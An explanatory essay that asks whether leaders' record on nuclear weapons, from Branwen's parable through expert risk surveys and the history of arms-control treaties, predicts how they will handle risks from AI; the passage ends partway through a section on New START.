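# Elite Inaction on Nuclear Risk and the Prospects for Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks

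## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

A few governments hold enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people within hours. The world has known what a single bomb can do since August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons exist today. Some writers treat how leaders have handled these weapons since then as evidence of how leaders will handle newer dangers, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) but also molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that would build objects atom by atom.

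In this debate, "elites" means people with unusual power over policy, money or technology: heads of government, senior officials, legislators, company leaders and the very rich. These groups have very different powers. A president can sign a treaty or order a launch, while a billionaire can do neither but can pay for research and campaigns that no government will fund. What one group did about nuclear weapons is therefore only weak evidence about another group.

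A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would severely harm people across the world, though the threshold for severity varies between studies. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. A nuclear war between large powers would be a global catastrophe on almost any definition, but people disagree about whether it would also be an existential one.

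Governments have mostly relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. A speaker at a briefing by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) dated the strategy to about 1950 and called it risky by design, since it works only while the threat of nuclear war stays real. Arms control means agreements that limit weapons, their testing or their deployment, usually with ways to check compliance. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons and provides for inspections.

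### Muehlhauser's question

Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Muehlhauser (2013) asked whether "elite decision-makers" could manage the arrival of human-level AI without the special efforts that some researchers thought necessary. He gave several reasons for worry, including that clever people said unreasonable things about AI safety and that many who had expected AI to arrive soon had not taken safety seriously. He also argued that elites had handled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War badly, and that AI might come suddenly. He sketched a hopeful argument that relied on AI giving visible warning signs, but did not accept it, partly because elites often fail to act "despite plenty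 of warning". He ended by asking readers for historical cases that resembled AI, and listed nuclear weapons as the first candidate.

By June 2013 Muehlhauser's own answer was "probably not". It appeared in *Elites and AI* (2013), a collection of other people's opinions that Muehlhauser described as unrepresentative. Several contributors had made comparisons with nuclear weapons and drawn opposite lessons from them. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had written in *Wired* that people had often been dishonest with themselves and one another about nuclear weapons, and saw this as a bad sign for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy also found some hope in the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. The researcher Jonah Sinick was more optimistic, because armies had used only two nuclear weapons in war and Sinick had expected worse.

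MIRI then asked Sinick to look at past cases more closely. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reported the first results. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Sinick had changed his view of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and now leaned toward counting it as evidence against the hope that elites would handle AI well. He wrote that leaders had taken a very large risk even if the chance of all-out nuclear war was only about 1%. He called this a guess from a shallow investigation.

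### Branwen's parable

The fullest version of the argument came a year later, in a story by Gwern Branwen (2014). *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* is set seventy years from now in a large Western country called Nacirema, where a government project produces a technology that could improve every part of the economy. Officials hurriedly use an early prototype in a poor foreign country, where cities collapse within days and up to hundreds of thousands of people die. A repressive rival to the east will obviously want the technology too, but experts expect it to need at least another decade to get it.

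A top scientist proposes giving the rival an ultimatum to accept inspection or face destruction. The scientist stands for the mathematician John von Neumann, although a reader objected that von Neumann had favoured a surprise attack. Other people suggest treaties, a United Nations agency, self-regulation by researchers, sharing the technology with all major countries, or giving it up. Nacirema's politicians do nothing that matters. The rival builds its own version in half the expected time, and an arms race begins. Branwen reveals only at the end that the story happened seventy years ago. "Nacirema" is "American" backwards, the technology is nuclear fission, and the rival is the Soviet Union.

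"Takeoff" in the title is jargon for the growth of AI from roughly human ability to something far more powerful. Branwen built the story around a slow takeoff, in which each doubling of the technology's power takes years, so politicians have a chance to respond. The comparison therefore has little bearing on an AI that outgrows human control in days.

In the discussion beneath the story Branwen spelled out the moral. Put as a series of steps, the argument runs:

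1. Two ruined cities had proved the danger by the end of 1945.
2. Experts with excellent credentials warned of an arms race and offered ways to prevent it.
3. Leaders had time, since the experts expected the Soviet bomb to take a decade or more.
4. Political leaders still took no meaningful preventive action.
5. AI is a harder case. People find its dangers harder to understand and its power harder to predict, a clear warning is less likely to come in time, and its civilian uses are greater.
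6. Political leaders will therefore probably take no meaningful preventive action on AI.

Branwen offered this as a rebuttal of Muehlhauser's supposed optimism, which was a little unfair because Muehlhauser had already answered "probably not". They also wrote about slightly different people. Muehlhauser meant elite decision-makers in government and business, while Branwen's story concerns politicians, and neither makes a case about the very rich.

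Much of the argument depends on what counts as "meaningful" action. One reader pointed out that governments have worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and shrink their stockpiles. Another thought the ultimatum was a terrible plan and concluded that leaders had been right to reject it, even if they did so out of inertia. Branwen replied that survival proves little about the wisdom of a policy, since nobody would be left to criticise one that had ended in ruin. The reader accepted this but still thought leaders had been right to reject the ultimatum. The argument requires that leaders had no plan, and rejecting a bad one does not show that.

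Readers also questioned whether nuclear war is an existential risk. Branwen granted that it would probably not kill everyone directly, but worried that industrial civilisation might never recover, because people have already used up most of the coal, oil and metal ore that a society with simple tools could reach. One critic answered that a country such as Australia could survive a superpower war largely intact. Branwen thought Australia too dependent on imported chips and medicines to sustain its industry alone. If the critic is right, leaders in 1945 faced a global catastrophic risk rather than an existential one, which is still a severe test but not the one Branwen described.

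### When an easier case is a good guide

The argument from nuclear weapons to AI is that nuclear weapons were the easier test, and whoever fails an easier test will probably fail a harder one of the same kind. Political scientists use a similar design, which Levy discusses in *Case Studies* (2008), based on "most likely" and "least likely" cases. A most-likely case is one in which a theory ought to hold if it holds anywhere, so a failure there is unusually strong evidence against the theory. Here the theory is that political leaders act on grave dangers once the evidence is clear. Branwen chose the late 1940s because, if a government was ever going to act, "this would seem to be the ideal scenario".

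The strength of such an argument depends on how similar the two tests are. A pupil who fails arithmetic will probably fail calculus, but not if the first failure was due to a fever on the day. This problem came up after Sinick, in *Other Existential Risks* (2010), criticised the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for relying on authority. A reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that people who get a simple question wrong, in this case the supposedly simple one of how to interpret quantum mechanics, can hardly do better on a hard one. Sinick asked how closely skill with that sort of evidence tracks skill with evidence about human survival. He gave the example of Alexander Grothendieck, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, whose ideas about saving humanity Sinick thought badly misguided.

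MIRI listed the features that would make a past case informative about AI. The danger should arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time, when the world has little experience of it, and require careful preparation and difficult international cooperation. Policy-makers should have strong personal reasons to succeed, and the stakes should be global. Sinick gave the Cuban Missile Crisis more weight than climate change because of personal incentives. Leaders in 1962 could expect to die in the war they risked, whereas the worst effects of warming fall mainly on poor people in poor countries.

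A danger can be easy to recognise but hard to remove. The danger of atomic bombs was obvious by 1946, but removing it required either the consent of Stalin's government or its defeat. Branwen's comparison is about how obvious the danger was, and in that respect the nuclear case does look easier. If the danger from AI turned out to be harder to recognise but easier to control, failure in the 1940s would no longer imply failure now.

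There is also the matter of what the failure is evidence for. Andrew Bennett, whose chapter *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* examines how far one case can support claims about others, recommends a Bayesian approach. The researcher starts with some degree of belief in each rival explanation and revises it according to how well each one predicted the evidence. For two explanations A and B, the rule is

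odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true).

Consider two explanations for the nuclear arms race: (A) leaders neglect any danger if addressing it wins them no votes, and (B) leaders saw the danger but had no acceptable way to remove it. Suppose the arms race was 90% likely under either explanation. It would then give no reason by itself to prefer one over the other. Now suppose the archives showed that presidents hardly ever discussed alternatives, and that this was 60% likely under A and 20% likely under B. The odds in favour of A would triple. These figures are invented, but Branwen's forecast about AI does depend on why leaders built more bombs, and the buildup alone cannot establish that. Some reasons might apply to AI better than others. Rivalry between states, for example, would apply only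 where states race to build AI.

### A different claim about people who dismiss the danger

Branwen's argument often appears alongside the claim that people who dismiss nuclear risk will also dismiss risks from AI and nanotechnology. I call the first the inaction argument and the second the carry-over claim. A commenter on the forum post *Are we already past the precipice* came close to making the carry-over claim, writing that most people do not believe nuclear war is likely, so nuclear war and dangerous AI both seem speculative.

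The same comment gives two reasons to doubt the carry-over claim. Its writer thought the culture of denial was much stronger around nuclear risk than around any other risk, and an attitude peculiar to nuclear weapons need not spread to other risks. The writer also cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk from AI at one in ten and from nuclear war at one in a thousand. Ord's readers could easily end up worried about AI and fairly relaxed about nuclear war, the opposite of what the claim would lead one to expect.

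The inaction argument is about people who recognise the danger. Branwen's politicians have seen the ruined cities and heard the experts, but they do nothing because the proposed remedy brings them no votes, revenue or support from a grateful industry. The carry-over claim is about people who do not recognise the danger, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. It is easy to confuse the two by treating inaction as proof of disbelief. A participant in the 2010 discussion of *Other Existential Risks* did this, inferring from AI researchers' failure to campaign that they had considered the danger and come to a different conclusion. They may have, but they might equally have been worried and too busy to campaign, or unsure what to do.

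The practical consequences differ too. Someone who thinks nuclear war is almost impossible may need better evidence, or an easier introduction to the subject. Another participant in the 2010 discussion suggested starting with asteroids, which are easy to understand and arouse little scepticism, and asking people for a very small contribution. The hope was that their concern would spread to other risks, which is an optimistic version of the carry-over claim. Emslie (2025) tested several messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about existential risk from AI performed worst in every demographic group, while warnings about jobs and children had the most power to mobilise people. The respondents were members of the public, so the result may not hold for ministers or company heads.

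None of this would help much with a head of government who already worries about nuclear war. Such a leader needs a workable alternative, a way to check that rivals are keeping to an agreement, and some political reward for trying. Denial complicates matters because a leader can acknowledge a danger in words while keeping it out of their thoughts and decisions. In an interview, that leader would seem to recognise the risk, even though they govern as if they didn't.

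### Rival explanations of inaction

Writers have explained the nuclear record in at least five ways, and more than one may be true of different leaders at different times.

- Disbelief: leaders did little because they never thought a nuclear war likely.
- Denial: leaders knew the danger but, as Joy suspected, deceived themselves and others about it.
- Bad incentives: politicians with short terms in office can always put off a threat that seems distant and has no simple solution, as *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* argues.
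- Lack of better options: leaders understood the danger and judged every available alternative to deterrence to be worse or out of reach.
- Leaders did act: governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons, cut their stockpiles and avoided nuclear war, so the charge of inaction is false or at least exaggerated.

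## Do powerful people believe that nuclear risk is serious?

The inaction argument assumes that leaders recognised the danger of nuclear war. Recognising a risk here means saying that it is serious, or giving an estimate that implies it is, whether or not one acts on it. The evidence comes from leaders' public statements, their remarks in private or after leaving office, and surveys in which informed people estimate the probability of nuclear war.

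A risk can be serious because it is likely or because it would do great harm. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) describes both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war as highly uncertain. Leaders have talked freely about the consequences but rarely about the likelihood.

### What leaders say in public

At their first meeting, in Geneva in November 1985, President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the official text (Reagan Library, 1985), they added that any conflict between their countries could be catastrophic and that neither would seek military superiority. Two years later, in a joint statement in Washington, they called the sentence their "solemn conviction" (*Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*, Los Angeles Times, 1987). Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed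 the principle in June 2021 (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation), eight months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

The sentence is about how a nuclear war would end and gives no probability of one, so a leader could sign it whether they put the chance of war at one in ten or one in a million. Signing it also required little of them, since the sentence by itself did not oblige anyone to give up a weapon. It is decent evidence that these leaders thought a nuclear war would be a disaster, but hardly any that they expected one.

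Deterrence makes public statements harder to interpret, because it works only if the other side believes the threat. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, discussed this problem in a letter to the journal Inference (2018). He quoted a 1995 report by US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces. In it, Strategic Command recommended making adversaries fear that the United States might become "irrational and vindictive" if attacked. An official who took that advice would try to sound less frightened of nuclear war than they were.

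### What they say in private or after leaving office

Officials have sometimes been more frank in private. At a top-secret Senate hearing in September 1980, which Hellman also quoted, Senator John Glenn complained that a threat to wipe out whole nations was difficult to make credible. Defense Secretary Harold Brown replied, "That is why we sound a little crazy when we talk about it."

The best-known case is Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. *In Retrospect* (McNamara and VanDeMark 1995) describes long private conversations in which he urged each president never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances. He believed that both had accepted his advice. None of the three could say so publicly, because NATO's policy was to keep the option of first use. In an interview with the National Security Archive, McNamara dated the first of these conversations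 to 1961 and called first use against a nuclear-armed opponent "suicide".

If McNamara's account is accurate, NATO's public position in the 1960s depended on a threat that two American presidents had privately decided not to carry out. Anyone who judged their beliefs by official policy would have misread them. The account also counts against explaining the nuclear record by leaders' disbelief in the risk, since the policy continued despite their doubts about it. But McNamara was recalling events from three decades earlier, had an obvious interest in appearing prudent, and was only inferring what the two presidents thought.

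His later criticism also addressed likelihood. In *Apocalypse Soon*, McNamara (2005) called American nuclear policy "immoral, illegal, militarily unnecessary, and dreadfully dangerous" and the risk of an accidental or inadvertent launch "unacceptably high". He recalled that during his time in office, the head of Strategic Air Command had to answer a special telephone by the third ring. If the call reported incoming missiles, the commander had two or three minutes to judge whether the warning was real, and about ten more to reach the president, advise him and pass on his decision. McNamara noted that the United States had received many false warnings.

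William Perry, secretary of defense in the 1990s, has also spoken out since leaving office. In a lecture at Stanford, he said that a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than during the Cold War and that most people were "blissfully unaware" of the danger (CISAC, *William Perry Warns of Nuclear Dangers in Drell Lecture*).

Former officials who give such warnings may not be typical. Those who left office unworried have little reason to write about it, so the public record probably overstates how anxious officials are as a group. Some officials may also hide their concern, which would bias the record in the other direction. Hellman reported a private conversation with someone who had held a high position in the command of American nuclear forces. This person did not want the public to learn how risky deterrence was, because people might then demand complete nuclear disarmament, which he considered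 even more dangerous. The account is second-hand and its source is anonymous, but the position it describes is coherent.

### What probability informed people give

Warnings such as "unacceptably high" don't specify how high the risk is. The largest attempt to get numbers from nuclear specialists is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They asked for the probability that by 2045, the centenary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

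The 110 experts had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Forty-one superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, also took part. The median participant in these two groups spent nine hours on two surveys between March and August 2024 and wrote thousands of words of explanation. Another 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

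The median expert gave a probability of 5%, the median superforecaster 1% and the median member of the public 10%. Views within each group varied widely. A quarter of the experts said 1% or less, and a quarter said 18.5% or more. The middle half of superforecasters gave estimates between 0.15% and 2.3%.

Participants who gave high estimates pointed to tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low estimates pointed to the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 and argued that most leaders are rational enough to avoid a catastrophe. Some added that killing 10 million people would take an extensive exchange with strikes on major cities. The 5% is an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe on that scale, not of any use of a nuclear weapon, so a single bomb that killed a million people would not count.

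It is hard to say whether the experts or the superforecasters deserve more trust. Most evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within one to six months, and nobody has a track record on nuclear catastrophes. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, provides some evidence in favour of specialists. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years, and found that specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The same researchers warned that experts have a career incentive to exaggerate the importance of their own subject.

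Williams and colleagues also asked participants to guess the median expert's answer. The third of experts who guessed worst gave a median risk estimate of 25%, compared with 2% for the third who guessed best. This might suggest that some of the highest estimates came from experts out of touch with their field. But experts who were good at guessing their colleagues' views on nearer-term events, such as an Iranian bomb by 2030, tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe.

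The sample is a limited guide to what powerful people believe. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from Eastern Europe or East Asia. The survey was available only in English. Most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks, a minority had government experience, and 40% were between 20 and 34 years old. Those with government affiliations tended to give lower estimates and those in advocacy organisations higher ones, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. The experts had also volunteered for a long survey about nuclear catastrophe, which may have attracted people who already worried about it.

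The participants thought governments could reduce the danger. The median expert expected six policies together to halve it, and one of them, a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, to cut it by a quarter. But the median expert gave that network only a 15% chance of adoption. The seminar in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) covered a later article version. The article's abstract, posted by the school's Belfer Center, gives the same medians of 5% and 1% and again lists crisis communication as the most promising policy.

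Earlier surveys used smaller samples and different definitions. In 2015 the think tank PS21 polled 50 security experts, including former senior military officers, on the chance of a nuclear conflict that would kill more people than the Second World War. They put the probability at 6.8% over 20 years, according to the think tank's summary, or 25 years, according to its main text. The table adds two older surveys that Williams and colleagues collected. The last column converts each forecast into the constant yearly risk that would produce it.

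| Who answered | Event | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 50 security experts, 2015 | A war deadlier than the Second World War within 20 years | 6.8% | 0.35% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

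The yearly figures from 2015 and 2024 are all lower than those from 1997 and 2005, but this does not mean that experts have become less worried, because the older surveys asked about any nuclear attack and the later ones asked about attacks that kill millions, which are less likely. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a much higher threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, and produced lower yearly figures than the 2024 experts did.

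### What business and policy leaders say in surveys

Some surveys reach people closer to power, though they ask vaguer questions. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,302 people from business, government, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They rated the likely impact of 33 risks from 1 to 7. "Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards" ranked 28th for likely impact over the next two years and 20th over the next ten. Only about 1% of respondents chose it as the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

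Respondents ranked nuclear weapons below both pollution (9th) and inflation (21st) over two years. On its face, this is the best evidence that powerful people do not think nuclear risk is serious, but the respondents probably did not think inflation would do more damage than a nuclear war. More likely, they marked nuclear weapons down because they did not expect anyone to use them, even though the question was about impact. Some may also have had nuclear war in mind when they rated a separate item, "state-based armed conflict", which 14% chose as the most likely crisis of 2026. Answers also differed by age, and the World Economic Forum reports that respondents under 30 ranked the weapons item tenth over ten years.

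Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about nuclear use in *Welcome to 2036*. In November and December 2025, they surveyed 447 strategists and forecasters, some of whom worked in government, for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. 22% expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years. The other 78% expected no use, up from 52% a year earlier. Amy Woolf, a former nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, suggested that people had become less worried about Russia using one in Ukraine.

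People who think nuclear use is less likely than not would have to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, whether they consider the chance negligible or put it at an alarming 30%. The 26-percentage-point change in a single year also suggests that such opinions follow the news, or depend a good deal on who responds.

Ordinary people do not seem especially complacent by comparison, despite Perry's remark. In the 2024 study, the public sample gave a higher median estimate than the experts, although its members came from a pool recruited through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in world affairs. Williams and colleagues also cite polls in which the share of American adults who thought nuclear war was likely within ten years rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024.

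### Why a small yearly risk is easy to ignore

Suppose that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe over a longer period is then

chance over *T* years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^*T*

The 2024 forecasts covered about 21 years. Over that period, a total chance of 5% implies a yearly chance of about 0.24%, or 1 in 410, and a total chance of 1% implies about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,100.

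Hellman used the same arithmetic to argue that society would not accept the risks of deterrence if it understood them. He supposed that the chance of a new world war was only 1 in 500 each year. A child born today who lives for 90 years would then have a 0.998^90, or about 83.5%, chance of never living through such a war. The remaining risk is 16.5%, or roughly one in six, the same as in Russian roulette.

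Hellman offered 1 in 500 as an illustration, not an estimate derived from data, but it is close to the yearly risk the median expert later implied. If the yearly risk stayed constant for 90 years, the total would be about 20% using the experts' figure and about 4% using the superforecasters'. Nobody knows whether it will stay constant for that long, so these totals only extrapolate the yearly figures.

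The same figures look very different to someone in office. At the median expert's estimate of 0.24% a year, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe during a four-year presidential term is just under 1%. A president could sincerely accept that estimate and still be 99% confident that no such catastrophe would happen before the next inauguration, while other problems are certain to need attention that week. Yet a 0.24% yearly risk of at least 10 million deaths means an expected toll of at least 24,000 deaths a year.

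People also tend to underestimate how quickly small risks add up. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. People commonly average the yearly figures instead, and conclude that the risk for the whole century is also 1%. Someone who makes this mistake could have a reasonable estimate of next year's risk and still badly underestimate the risk over their grandchildren's lifetimes.

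Experience does little to correct such errors. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe were 0.05%, the chance of eighty years without one would be about 96%. At 0.24% it would be about 82%, and even at 1% it would be 45%. The long peace since 1945 is therefore only modest evidence against the higher estimates, although people living through it may feel that each quiet year proves the system works.

An average also obscures when the risk occurs. Most of it probably falls in a few weeks of crisis, separated by long periods of very low risk. The median expert in the 2024 study would roughly triple their estimate if fighting between Russia and the United States killed 500 people. A leader might therefore be right to feel fairly safe on an ordinary day, but many protective measures, such as a reliable hotline, must be in place before a crisis begins.

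### What sitting leaders believe

The 5% figure comes from experts, so it doesn't show what presidents and prime ministers think. Leaders may put the risk higher because they have seen secret reports of accidents and false alarms, or lower because they trust their own judgement in a crisis. They may also have no estimate at all. Hellman knew of no government that had estimated the risk of deterrence failing and destroying civilisation. He no longer had a security clearance, but he had asked people who did, as well as senior staff at Strategic Command, and found no sign of such a study.

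Officials sometimes receive probability estimates for a particular crisis. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies estimated a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Biden reportedly spoke of "Armageddon" after the briefing, and the government began a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, explained American reluctance to supply Ukraine with long-range weapons by saying that even a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use "from 5 to 15 per cent" would be extremely serious.

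These numbers are not directly comparable with the 5% by 2045, because they concern the use of a nuclear weapon in one war under particular conditions, and Blinken's may have been only an illustration. They are still the clearest evidence that sitting leaders can take a nuclear probability seriously enough to change what they do, at least once a crisis has begun.

Even when advisers have estimated a probability, they may not convey it clearly to the leader. Williams and colleagues recount that in 1961 the American military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success. They told Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. A leader who asked several forecasters about nuclear war might not learn much either. In March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear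 weapon during the following month, and Kwong and colleagues note that the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

Almost all of this evidence is American. The surveys do not report results for the very rich separately, and the memoirs and leaks come mainly from Washington. We can only guess how likely Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping or Kim Jong Un considers a nuclear war to be.

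## What have governments and wealthy people done about it?

According to Branwen, political leaders took no meaningful preventive action once the danger was clear. This is nearly right for the late 1940s, the period Branwen had in mind. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the talks failed. Soviet scientists tested their own bomb in August 1949. Apart from a 1959 treaty that kept weapons out of Antarctica, the two superpowers accepted no binding limit on their nuclear activities until 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima. By then the United States alone had more than 25,000 warheads.

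Governments did a good deal more after 1963, and a fair test of the premise has to include it.

### Hotlines, test bans and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow sometimes took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. *The Washington Summit*, a Los Angeles Times list of nuclear agreements, includes further hotline deals in 1971 and 1984. A hotline gives leaders a way to explain an accident or a false alarm before the other side reacts, although it doesn't remove any weapons. The experts in the 2024 survey favoured extending hotlines to all nuclear-armed states.

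Also in 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Masters and Baumgartner's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control* says the treaty reflected growing international concern about fallout. It did much less to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and continued until the early 1990s. A treaty banning all test explosions followed in 1996 but has never taken effect. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion this century, although the American government now alleges that China has resumed testing.

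The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the broadest of these agreements, with 190 member countries. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, and those that had them promised to pursue disarmament. In 1963, Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers, but today there are nine. The treaty does not account for the whole difference, since many governments never wanted a bomb and others preferred to rely on American protection. But South Africa dismantled six finished weapons and joined the treaty in 1991. A world with nine nuclear powers is probably much safer than the one Kennedy feared.

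### Cutting the arsenals

Early limits on nuclear weapons were weak. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes for five years, but not the number of warheads. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. The world total of nuclear warheads kept rising until 1986, when it reached about 70,300.

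The real cuts began a year later, when Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles and to let each other's inspectors watch. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991. In July of that year, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). Each country had more than 10,000 deployed warheads in 1990, and both agreed to cut that number to well below 6,000 by 2009.

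Governments took some of the largest steps without a treaty. In September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces and surface ships around the world, and he took its bombers off alert. Gorbachev responded with similar measures within days. Neither side could inspect what the other had done, and either could have reversed its own measures.

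When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its warheads were left in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In late 1991 two American senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The programme eventually cost billions. By the end of 1996 all three countries had handed their warheads to Russia. Under a separate deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and American power stations bought it as fuel between 1993 and 2013.

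Leaders also made their own weapons harder to fire by mistake. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that local troops could not use them without a code from higher command. *Arms Control Treaties* lists a 1988 agreement under which Washington and Moscow warn each other before launching long-range missiles, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. These safeguards depended on the officers who ran them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years, which the Air Force has denied. In 2000 Washington and Moscow agreed to build a joint centre for sharing launch warnings, but they never opened it.

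Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025, since updated), a Federation of American Scientists count, that the nine nuclear-armed countries had about 12,187 warheads by the start of 2026, 83% fewer than in 1986. They note that most of the decline happened in the 1990s, though officials like to credit current or recent agreements.

The table, which draws mainly on Masters and Baumgartner's chronology, sets out what became of the main agreements.

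| Year signed | Agreement | Main purpose | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial test ban | Stop tests above ground and under water | In force |
| 1968 | NPT | Stop the spread of nuclear weapons | In force |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Limit missile defences | US left in 2002 |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | Destroy medium-range missiles | US left in 2019 |
| 1991 | START | Cut long-range weapons | Expired in 2009 |
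| 1992 | Open Skies | Allow observation flights | US left in 2020 |
| 1993 | START II | Cut long-range weapons further | Never took effect |
| 1996 | Comprehensive test ban | Stop all test explosions | Never took effect |
| 2010 | New START | Cap long-range weapons | Expired in February 2026 |

The agreements still in force require relatively little of the American and Russian arsenals. Every treaty that limited the number of missiles, warheads or missile defences those two countries could have has ended. The United States sometimes had cause to withdraw. Before it left the INF Treaty, for example, it had accused Russia for years of building a missile that the treaty prohibited, which Russia denied.

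### The weapons that remain

The world total of nuclear warheads still falls each year because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired long ago, but the number of usable weapons has recently risen. According to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, the total fell by 144 in the latest year, while the number available to armed forces rose by 141, to 9,745. The danger has therefore, if anything, grown, even though the total fell.

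About 2,100 warheads, nearly all of them American or Russian, are on high alert, ready for use at short notice. Bombers came off alert when the Cold War ended, but missiles stayed on it, so officers would still have only minutes to judge whether a warning was real, as in McNamara's day.

Most nuclear-armed countries are also building up their arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)'s *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes China's arsenal as the fastest-growing, with about 620 warheads and hundreds of missiles already loaded into new silo fields. President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in French warheads in March 2026 and stopped publishing their number. Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads and is speeding up production of bomb material. SIPRI expects the total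 number of warheads worldwide to start rising in the coming years, as dismantling slows and new deployments speed up.

China is building up its arsenal, but even 1,000 warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile. The United States is replacing almost its entire nuclear force. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year. Some of that money pays for safer weapons and more reliable communications, so it isn't all evidence of indifference to risk, but it does show that governments plan to keep these weapons for decades. The NPT's members met in spring 2026 to review the treaty and failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row.

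### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons was New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010. The Nuclear Museum summarises its limits as 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers and heavy bombers for each side. The 800 included launchers not in use. Both countries met the limits by February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. In 2021 Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed.

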